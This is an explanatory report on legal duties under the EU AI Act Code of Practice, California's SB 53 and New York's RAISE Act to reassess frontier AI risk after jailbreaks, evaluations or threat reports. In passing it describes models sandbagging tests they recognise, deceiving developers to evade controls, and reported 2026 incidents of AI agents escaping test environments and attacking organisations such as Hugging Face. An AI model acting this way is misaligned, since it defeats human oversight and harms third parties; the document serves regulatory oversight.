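# New External Research and the Changing State of the Art as Triggers for Reassessing Frontier AI Risk

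## What it means to reopen a frontier AI risk conclusion

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It learns from a very broad body of data and can write, program, analyse documents and operate software, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build such models and sell access to them. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's threshold is currently 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above it. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher.

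Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is too dangerous to sell. The usual worries are that it could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape its operators' control. The developer tests the model and adds safeguards to stop or limit dangerous use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A risk conclusion is the developer's written judgement, with reasons, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Reopening it means asking whether those reasons still hold given something learned since. They may well hold, in which case the conclusion stands with better support than before.

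### What a risk conclusion rests on

The most detailed legal description of a risk conclusion is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for companies covered by the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Code first writes a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. The framework defines risk tiers by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. The company then tests the model, compares the results with the tiers, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It explains why it considers the risk acceptable in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Developers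 choose how much risk to accept, but CSET points out that they have to choose in advance, which makes it harder to change the limit just before a launch.

Suppose a developer concludes that its model adds little to the danger of a biological attack. That conclusion might rest on four claims. The model scored below the dangerous tier on tests of laboratory planning. Those tests measured roughly the best performance the model is capable of. Refusal training and filters block the hazardous information it could otherwise provide. The people likely to misuse it are individuals with little money, who would give up before they defeated the filters.

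The conclusion rests on premises about capability, test methods, safeguards and attackers, and outsiders can disprove any of them even if the model has not changed. The premise about capability may fail because a research group writes better prompts, connects the model to specialist software or gives it more computing time per question, and so raises its score past the tier that the developer thought out of reach. This work is called elicitation, and a developer that does too little of it will underrate its own model. The premise about test methods fails if someone shows that the model can recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The results then lack external validity, meaning that they no longer predict what the model does outside the test. A safeguard that once held may fail after someone posts a way round it.

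Developers can observe attackers less than anything else a risk conclusion depends on, yet their assumptions about attackers can be very specific. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the European Commission's Code describes the standard non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A published account of a criminal group with more people or money, or of an ordinary group that got the same result for a tenth of the price, would directly contradict such an assumption.

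A contradicted premise does not always invalidate the conclusion, because the safety margin exists to absorb some error. Signatories of the Code have to account for under-elicitation and circumvented safeguards when they size that margin, so reassessment depends partly on whether the new finding goes beyond what the margin allowed for. It also depends on which premise the conclusion relies on. A technique that gets past a model's refusals changes little if the developer's case is that the model lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon, but it undermines a case that relies on filters to contain that knowledge. The Code helps a regulator tell which case a developer is making, since a Model Report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk with the model's abilities fully elicited.

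Outside events can also lower a risk. Under both US state laws, a danger from information already publicly available in substantially similar form does not count as a catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore reopen a conclusion because the hazardous information has since become easy to find elsewhere, but if it reopened conclusions only to lower its risk estimates, it would need to justify doing so.

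### Where outside information comes from

Jailbreak reports, third-party evaluations and threat-intelligence reports prompt most reassessments. A jailbreak report describes a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold, so it mostly bears on the premise about safeguards. A third-party evaluation is a test of a model by a body independent of its developer, and it mostly bears on the premises about capability and test methods. A threat-intelligence report describes how real attackers behave, including how they use AI models. It mostly bears on the premise about attackers, though a good report on one criminal campaign may bear on all four premises.

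Little of this material goes directly to developers. It appears in preprints, conference talks, forum posts and security blogs, so Signatories of the Code have to look for it through methods such as literature reviews, web searches and monitoring public forums and known malware. They also have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, in many cases including a version with the fewest safeguards.

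### Five steps from a publication to a disclosure

An outside finding leads to a legal duty, when it does, by a chain of steps.

1. The developer learns of the information. The awkward cases concern information that it missed. Many legal systems treat a company as knowing what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, and a developer that reads nothing cannot count on ignorance as a defence.
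2. It judges whether the information is material, meaning important enough that it could change the risk conclusion. Plenty of jailbreaks drop out here. One that gets a model to write insults has no bearing on a conclusion about nerve agents, unless the same technique also works on questions about chemistry.
3. It reassesses. The developer goes back to the parts of its analysis that the finding touches, runs new tests if it needs them, and decides afresh whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories of the Code may keep the parts of the old assessment that are still sound.
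4. It acts on the result. It may strengthen a filter, restrict who can use the model, withdraw the model altogether, or do nothing because the conclusion held.
5. It tells the regulator or the public, according to which law applies.

Information that passes the second step is a reassessment trigger, which obliges the developer to re-examine the conclusion but not to abandon it. The test is whether the finding could change the conclusion, because only a reassessment can show whether it does. A developer that waits for proof that its conclusion is wrong is trying to complete the third step before the second.

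In practice the fourth step often comes early. A company that discovers a serious hole in its filters will patch it that afternoon and write the analysis later, and it should. But the company still needs to do the reassessment. Blocking one published prompt stops that prompt, but it does not show how many similar prompts exist or how long a motivated person would take to find the next one. The original conclusion depended on estimates of both.

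The steps also separate three failures that look alike from outside because each leaves a company's public document out of date. The evidence is monitoring logs if the company missed a paper, a dated note of reasons (or the lack of one) if it read the paper and wrongly dismissed it, and the history of filings if it reassessed its model properly but told nobody.

### Who has to do this, and since when

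By December 2026 two of the three main laws were in force and New York's was weeks away. Their subject matter overlaps without coinciding.

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Companies may sign the Code, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a company that does not sign must convince the AI Office of its compliance by other means. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. It is not entirely clear how much protection signing gives. CSET described a "presumption of conformity",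 but the Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Latham & Watkins expected that signatories could still be fined, though adherence would count towards a smaller fine.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came on the market after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but the duties on general-purpose models and the power to fine their providers already apply (The Legal 500, 2026,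 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*).

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and notes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In November the Commission went further, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after recent incidents, according to a press report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Those questions concern the companies' own incidents rather than outside research, but they are still about reassessment.

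California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, only "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

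New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must register with the state by the day the Act takes effect (The Paypers, 2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

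Because the compute thresholds differ, a model trained with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU rules but neither state law. The harms covered also differ. Both states regulate catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The EU list also includes the manipulation of large populations. Research showing that a model is far more persuasive than its developer had believed would therefore bear directly on a risk conclusion under the EU rules, but would rarely matter under California or New York law.

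### Current methods and old conclusions

The duty to revisit a conclusion already reached about a particular model is easily confused with the duty to keep methods current. Keeping methods current means testing and managing risk with up-to-date techniques. This duty governs a developer's next assessment, and a developer breaches it by testing a 2027 model with 2024 tools. The duty to revisit applies to past assessments. A developer breaches it by leaving a conclusion in place after a paper has removed the main support for it, even if the developer has since updated its methods.

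A developer may have to reassess a model without updating its testing methods, or update its methods without reassessing a model. If a published jailbreak reliably defeats the filters on a model already on sale, the developer has to look at that model again, even if its testing methods are as good as anyone's. If researchers publish a more sensitive test of hacking skill, the developer should adopt it for its next model, but whether it must also reassess the old one depends on how close the old result was to the threshold for the dangerous tier. If the old model fell far short, a somewhat more sensitive test is unlikely to change the conclusion.

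In the EU, it is understandable to confuse the duty to keep methods current with the duty to reopen a risk conclusion, because under the European Commission's Code the same development can trigger both. Signatories must keep their frameworks and model evaluations at least at the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice (what providers of such models accept as the best methods at the time). The Code also lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. A single paper can therefore oblige a company both to change its methods and to reopen a conclusion, and doing one does not fulfil the other duty.

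The US state laws focus mainly on methods. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and they must publish a summary of a model's risk assessment when they release a new or substantially modified model. The New York State Senate's text does not expressly require them to revisit the assessment of an unchanged model, and Gluck's comparison lists no such duty for California. A developer could in principle update its framework every year and never reassess an unchanged model after releasing it.

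The developer's own framework may close that gap, because both states penalise a large developer that fails to follow it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document from a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53 and has a separate heading for updates to Model Reports. A company that published one framework of this kind for both the EU and the US would have promised Californians, too, that it will revisit old conclusions. California's Attorney General could then try to enforce a promise that the company made with the EU in mind, at least where the risk is also a catastrophic one.

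## When the EU Code of Practice requires an updated risk report

Of the three regimes, only the European one has an express rule about revisiting a conclusion about a model that has not changed. The rule is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which has ten Commitments divided into numbered Measures. Measure 7.6 governs updates to the Model Report. Other Measures set out what the developer must watch for, how much of its old assessment it must redo and when it must show the AI Office the result.

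### What triggers an update

Signatories must update a Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" their justification for accepting the model's risks. The European Commission's text gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer itself named as defeating its justification has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies or the resources it can draw on have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per question.
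3. People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have undermined the external validity of past evaluations, materially improved evaluation methods, or given some other reason to think the risk assessment materially inaccurate.

Outside research will mostly fall under the fifth example and sometimes under the first. The list is open, so a finding that fits none of the five examples can still require an updated report.

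The doubt has to concern the Model Report's justification, which is easier to undermine than its conclusion. If a published jailbreak defeats the filters the report relies on, the company's scientists may think, perhaps rightly, that the model knows too little biology to be dangerous anyway. But the company still has to give the AI Office a new justification that holds, and do the testing to support it.

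### Conditions that the developer names itself

Measure 7.2 requires a developer to list in its Model Report the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has little room to dispute that the justification fails, because it has already conceded the point.

The conditions under which a developer's justification would fail are more useful when they are precise. If a company writes that its justification fails if its safeguards turn out to be much weaker than expected, nobody can check whether that has happened. It could instead write that the justification fails if an outsider finds a jailbreak that works on more than half of a given set of hazardous biology questions and the company cannot block it within two weeks. The company could then quickly determine whether a newly published jailbreak counts.

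Developers have an incentive to keep the list of conditions short and vague. However, Measure 7.2 covers every reasonably foreseeable condition, so a report that leaves out an obvious one is defective from the start. The other four examples in Measure 7.6 also apply whatever the list contains. The AI Office receives the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires, and can compare the list with what later happened.

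Outsiders usually cannot tell whether new research has met one of the conditions under which a developer's justification for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not expressly require it to include these conditions. A researcher who breaks a model's filters may therefore have met one without knowing it.

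### Whether a better test is enough on its own

The fifth example in Measure 7.6 covers two different situations. In one, a finding undermines the external validity of tests that the developer has already run, for instance by showing that models deliberately do badly on a hacking test they recognise. A developer that relied on the score then loses part of its justification. In the other, someone invents a better method. This does not in itself show that earlier results were wrong, so it is less clear why it should oblige a developer to reopen a finished assessment.

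On the wording alone, a better evaluation method seems to be enough to require an updated report. The Code lists developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" as an example of reasonable grounds, without requiring that the improvement affect the result. There is also a practical argument for this reading. Nobody knows whether a new method would change a result until someone tries it, and a developer that could wait for evidence of a changed result would have a reason not to try.

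The surrounding text, however, suggests that a new method does not require an update if it would give the same answer. All five examples illustrate grounds for believing that something has undermined the justification, which such a method would not do. The fifth example ends with developments that "for other reasons suggest" a materially inaccurate assessment, and "other" implies that a better method matters because it also suggests inaccuracy.

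The broad reading would also have strange results. In its *Call for participants* of November 2026, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluation, which gives outside evaluators extended, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents. If everyone agreed that embedded evaluation is a material improvement on existing methods, every Signatory would have to reassess every model it sells, including those nowhere near a dangerous tier.

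EU lawyers interpret legal texts by their wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the Commitment on who inside a company answers for risk, interprets the Code this way. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a provision effective. The Code's recitals (its introductory statements of principle) call for interpreting it according to its purpose because AI develops so fast, but they also make scrutiny proportionate to the risk and excuse Signatories from repeating assessments that are still appropriate.

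Under the most defensible reading, which lies between these two, a developer must find out whether a materially better method matters for each model on sale, and must update the report if there is a real chance that it does. Suppose a company's dangerous tier starts at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory planning. Its model scored 35%, and the company allowed a margin of 10 points for abilities that its testers had missed. If a new prompting method raises the scores of comparable models by about 5 points, the increase fits within the margin, and a dated note explaining this should be enough. If it raises them by 20 points, the model would probably score about 55%. That is still below the tier but well above the 45% the company allowed for, so the company must update the report even though its conclusion may not change.

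This reading leaves developers some room to decide that an improvement is too small to matter, but under Measure 10.1 Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could also settle the question, because Signatories accept that the chapter must follow any guidance it issues on the Act. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with ongoing guidance from the AI Office between reviews on how to comply in light of new developments.

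### Redoing the assessment and checking the framework

Under Measure 1.2, the same grounds that require an updated report under Measure 7.6 also require a full risk assessment, so editing the existing report is not enough. In the assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The updated report must contain the results and a changelog describing what changed and why.

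Signatories may keep whatever is still sound in an earlier assessment, which makes the duty much less burdensome. If a paper concerns only a test of biological knowledge, for example, a Signatory can keep its hacking test results. But it has to rerun the biology test, revise its estimate of biological risk, and decide again whether that risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable.

Measure 1.2 also provides for responses short of a full reassessment. Throughout a model's life, Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define in their frameworks. A trigger point may be a date, a stage of development or an increase in the computing power available to the model. Depending on the results of these tests and its monitoring, a Signatory then investigates more widely or more deeply, or goes through the full process. A developer that is unsure about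 a new paper should use these lighter tests, which it can run within days.

The same paper may also be a reason to reassess the developer's safety framework. Under Measure 1.3, Signatories must assess the framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". This trigger is more forward-looking than the one for Model Reports. If researchers have good evidence that a type of filter will fail against the next generation of jailbreaks, a company whose framework relies on that filter has to assess the framework before the filter fails. One of the Code's examples is safeguards that are likely to become materially less effective.

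Even without a triggering event, a company must assess its framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market, and every 12 months after that. It checks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed them. If the framework needs changing, the company must update it without undue delay. Neither the assessment nor the update reopens the conclusion on a particular model, but a company that finds its jailbreak testing inadequate will have trouble explaining why the Model Reports that relied on that testing are still valid.

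### Why the six-month update misses outside changes

Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. No update is due if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available resources have not changed since the last report. Because of this exemption, the six-month rule is of little use for catching anything that the event-driven rule has missed.

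Suppose a company starts selling a model in January and never changes it. In March, a university group publishes prompts that double the model's score on a hacking test. In July, the company can truthfully tell the AI Office that the model is the same as in January, and it does not have to submit a six-month update. The company will reassess its January conclusion about the model's risk only if it treats the March paper as reasonable grounds for an update.

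The AI Office might reply that the model's capabilities have changed, because people can now get more out of it. The Code's glossary partly supports this reply, since it defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities. But it also says the aim of that work is to measure accurately what the model can already attain, which supports the company. Relying on the AI Office's argument would be risky when the event-driven rule covers the case without it.

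A company also does not have to make the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The six-month requirement does not apply to models that are no longer among a company's most capable, even if thousands of businesses still use them.

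Outside research can remove the reference-model exemption. A model loses its status as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, so a finding about one model can affect every later model that relied on the comparison. A model placed on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without having a Model Report. Research on such a model may therefore matter a great deal, even though the model has no report to update.

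The company continues its annual framework assessment and any lighter tests it has scheduled by date even when a model is unchanged. If these find a problem, the event-driven duty applies.

### Whether a developer can plead ignorance

An update is due within a reasonable time after the Signatory "becomes aware of the grounds" for it. Under this wording alone, a Signatory could avoid updates by not looking for such grounds, but other Measures mostly prevent this by requiring it to look for them.

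Some of the search duties apply only during a full assessment. Measure 2.1 requires the company to take into account relevant information that the AI Office, its scientific panel or bodies endorsed by the AI Office send to it or publish. Measure 3.1 covers web searches and literature reviews for information that could bear on any model. A company's claim that it didn't know about a paper matters most when the paper appears between two full assessments, because neither Measure requires a new search then.

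Companies have two continuing duties under the Code. Measure 3.5 requires them to carry out appropriate monitoring of a model for as long as it is on the market, partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code's examples include watching forums and malware, offering bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), and supporting independent research on the model. Measure 9.1 requires companies to review sources such as media reports, incident databases and research papers for information about serious incidents. A company would also find it hard to keep its framework at the state of the art without following the literature.

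A developer that missed a prominent paper on its own model would therefore gain little by saying so. Missing the paper might excuse a late update, but it would also be evidence that the company had failed to monitor. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can penalise negligent breaches of the Act as well as intentional ones, so ignorance is not a general defence to a fine either.

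The defence is stronger in two situations. The first is when a company monitors sensibly but misses a post on an obscure forum, since nothing in the Code suggests that it must find everything. The second is when it misses a paper about testing methods in general, because the continuing duties concern the model and serious incidents, and so cover such a paper less clearly than a jailbreak of the model itself. The company could then say that it was monitoring what Measure 3.5 required, and the AI Office would have to argue from the purpose of the monitoring or from the duty to keep the framework current.

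The Code leaves open whose awareness counts. A research engineer may read a paper on the day it appears, months before it reaches anyone who can order a reassessment. Signatories must give the people responsible for risk adequate access to information, so a company whose engineers have no way to pass on what they read to its risk staff would struggle to argue that it became aware only when those staff did. If an outside evaluator emails its findings to the developer, the date of the email removes doubt about when the developer became aware.

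### Deadlines

The Code's deadlines for reports and frameworks depend on what has happened.

| Event | What the Signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a new model | Give the AI Office a Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Complete the full reassessment and the updated report | Before the changed version goes on the market |
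| Outside developments undermine its justification | Complete the updated report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" of becoming aware of the grounds |
| One of its most capable models has changed, and no exemption applies | Give the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months |
| It confirms an updated Model Report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |
| It has grounds to doubt its framework, or 12 months pass | Assess the framework | Whichever comes sooner |
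| It confirms a framework or an update to it | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |

A report is "confirmed" when it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The company therefore controls when the five days begin, and slow approval can delay disclosure. The separate duty to finish the update in a reasonable time limits this delay, because finishing includes internal approval. To avoid holding up a release, a company may also delay giving the AI Office a report or update by up to 15 business days. It may do so only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it promptly provides an interim report. The interim report must contain the company's justification, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

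The Code does not define a reasonable time in days or months. It is much more exact about serious incidents. If a model's involvement led to one, the initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The drafters chose not to set a deadline for outside findings, probably because the work varies so much. Rerunning one automated test takes a day, while a new study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work may take months. Six months looks like a sensible outer limit for most cases, since the Code expects a complete update that often for leading models that have merely changed. That is an inference from the structure of Measure 7.6, and a company with an unusually difficult study could contest it.

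The reasonable time that the Code allows applies only to the report. Under Measure 4.2, Signatories may continue to make a model available only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and they must act as soon as they can reasonably foresee that the risks will shortly become unacceptable. They may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The Code is less clear about what a company must do while it doubts its old determination but has not yet made a new one. A cautious developer would treat a serious doubt as a reason to restrict the relevant use in the meantime, particularly if the restriction would cause little disruption.

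### Developers that have not signed

The Code binds only companies that sign it. Article 55 of the AI Act sets legal duties for every provider of a model with systemic risk, signatory or not. It requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not mention Model Reports, conditions named in advance, six-month updates or a five-day deadline.

The Act does not expressly require providers to reopen a conclusion about risk, but it is hard to read the Act without such a duty. The obligation to assess and mitigate risks continues after a model goes on sale. The Code's first recital relies on recitals 114 and 115 of the Act for the principle that providers should assess risks continuously, before and after release. A provider that left an assessment in place after research had refuted it would have no current assessment of the risk. Article 53 separately requires providers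 to keep their technical documentation up to date, including the results of evaluations.

A non-signatory can therefore choose the form of its reassessments and, to some extent, their timing, but it must defend those choices without an agreed standard to point to. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information suggest that it expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If so, a non-signatory with no equivalent to Measure 7.6 should expect to explain what it does when a new jailbreak appears, and would be wise to put its answer in writing in advance.

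The fines come from the Act, not the Code, so to fine a Signatory that ignored Measure 7.6, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the Act, most likely Article 55. Signing the Code would make this easier to show, because the company had accepted in advance that developments of this kind call for an update.

### How the Commission can force the issue

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, tools it can use when a developer does not reopen a conclusion on its own. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can formally alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level. An alert could quickly turn an academic finding into a regulatory matter, since panel members read the published research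 too. If the panel's concerns were public, or the AI Office passed them on, the developer could no longer claim to be unaware of them.

Companies that build products on a model can also start the process by complaining to the AI Office that the model's provider has infringed the Act. According to Mondaq's commentary, these complaints are likely to become an important source of cases. A developer's staff could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool if management ignores a relevant paper.

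Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information showing that a provider complies with the Act. If it suspected a failure to reassess, it would probably ask for the monitoring records, the changelogs, and the notes on why the provider did or did not treat a finding as material. The provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. This would be the most direct response to a dispute over a published finding, because the AI Office could run the new test and check whether the old result still holds. Article 93 then allows the Commission to require corrective measures and, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines under Article 101 depend on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a company that leaves a refuted conclusion in place for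 a year risks a larger fine than one that corrects it a month late.

The AI Office may not have the staff to do much of this at once. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting recommended that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 people, assuming that only about five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Few regulators could rerun the evaluations behind every contested paper, so most cases will depend on the records that companies keep.

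### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers, probably on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives, though Mondaq gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered safety and security, including independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. In effect, the AI Office was asking whether companies have systems that would alert them to outside findings.

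According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the parts of the Act that cover certain AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq's commentary does not extend that choice to providers of general-purpose models, who can be fined for ignoring an Article 91 request.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the recipients of the Commission's binding requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. That summer, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

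The Commission then sent the two companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report of 9 November, quotes Virkkunen as saying they were sent the previous Friday, although Bloomberg's sources say they were sent in October. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She attributed this to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents are doing.

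The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions, some of which came from the panel. The AI Office asked the companies what they had changed in their risk assessment. It also asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment and whether any had affected the EU. The first question comes close to asking whether the companies had reopened their risk conclusions. A company that had not done so would have to admit it or risk a fine for misleading the Commission by inventing a reassessment. The Commission's account mentions no formal alert from the panel, so the panel seems to have advised the AI Office without using its Article 90 power to issue one.

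Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No public account of the requests attributes them to a published jailbreak, a third-party evaluation or an academic paper, and Measure 7.6 remains untested on outside research.

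The first legal dispute may be over whether the Act covers models still in testing, rather than over reassessment. Some lawyers argue that it does not, and the Act does contain research exemptions. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, whose commitments on risk assessment expressly cover development before release. The duty to update a Model Report is narrower, because a company has to produce the report only when it puts a model on the market. If researchers publish a finding that bears on a model a developer uses only internally, the developer may still have to reassess the risk under Measure 1.2 but may have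 no report to update or send to the AI Office.

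## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require

Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the EU Code's Measure 7.6. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes, and penalises those that do not follow it. A new jailbreak or a better test therefore creates a duty in either state only through the developer's existing promises or later claims. New York nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2025.

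### The rule that New York dropped

The RAISE Act passed the New York Senate on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. The bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) required large developers to write a "safety and security protocol" and review it every year. The review had to account for changes in their models' capabilities and in industry best practices, and developers had to modify the protocol if necessary.

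Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the whole article with a text modelled on SB 53. Section 1421, which contains the main duties, is the same in the amendment printed by the New York State Assembly (2026) and in the codified law in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Neither text includes the requirement to account for new capabilities and best practices.

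| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the annual review must cover | Changes in model capabilities and industry best practices | Not specified |
| Limit on release | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, kept for five years after deployment ends | Public summaries of assessments and results |
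| Incidents to report | Include critical failures of controls, if they show an increased risk | Mostly actual harm |
| False statements | Prohibited if made knowingly, in or about required documents | Prohibited on any occasion, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Available | Not mentioned |

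The annual review in the 2025 bill would not have required a quick response to a new paper. A developer could have waited up to a year for its next review, which would have covered the protocol, not the risk conclusion on any one model. But a developer that ignored a test the rest of the industry had adopted would have violated the statute itself.

New York dropped two other provisions that might have mattered more. The 2025 bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. "Deploy" included making a model available to others, so a developer that kept selling a model after research had shown it to be dangerous might have been in breach, and would have had to reassess the model to find out.

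The bill also required developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition included the critical failure of a technical control that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, which arguably covers a jailbreak that defeats a model's filters on weapons questions. The amended law kept the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) but narrowed the definition. In both states, a critical safety incident now involves either death, injury or other actual harm, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A published jailbreak that has harmed no one is not reportable in either state.

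### What a framework must contain

The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 list the same ten subjects for a framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording gives its Attorney General a better argument against a framework of general statements.

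One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices". The developer must have a way of incorporating them and follow it. Neither state lists the standards or requires the newest technique, and even a good preprint is not consensus while laboratories are still arguing about it. The EU's requirement to keep evaluations at the state of the art would cover such a preprint much sooner.

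Developers can fulfil this duty in very different ways. One might write that it reviews published standards every January and explains in writing any decision not to adopt one, which an outsider with access to its records could check. Another might write that industry practice informs its approach, which commits it to almost nothing.

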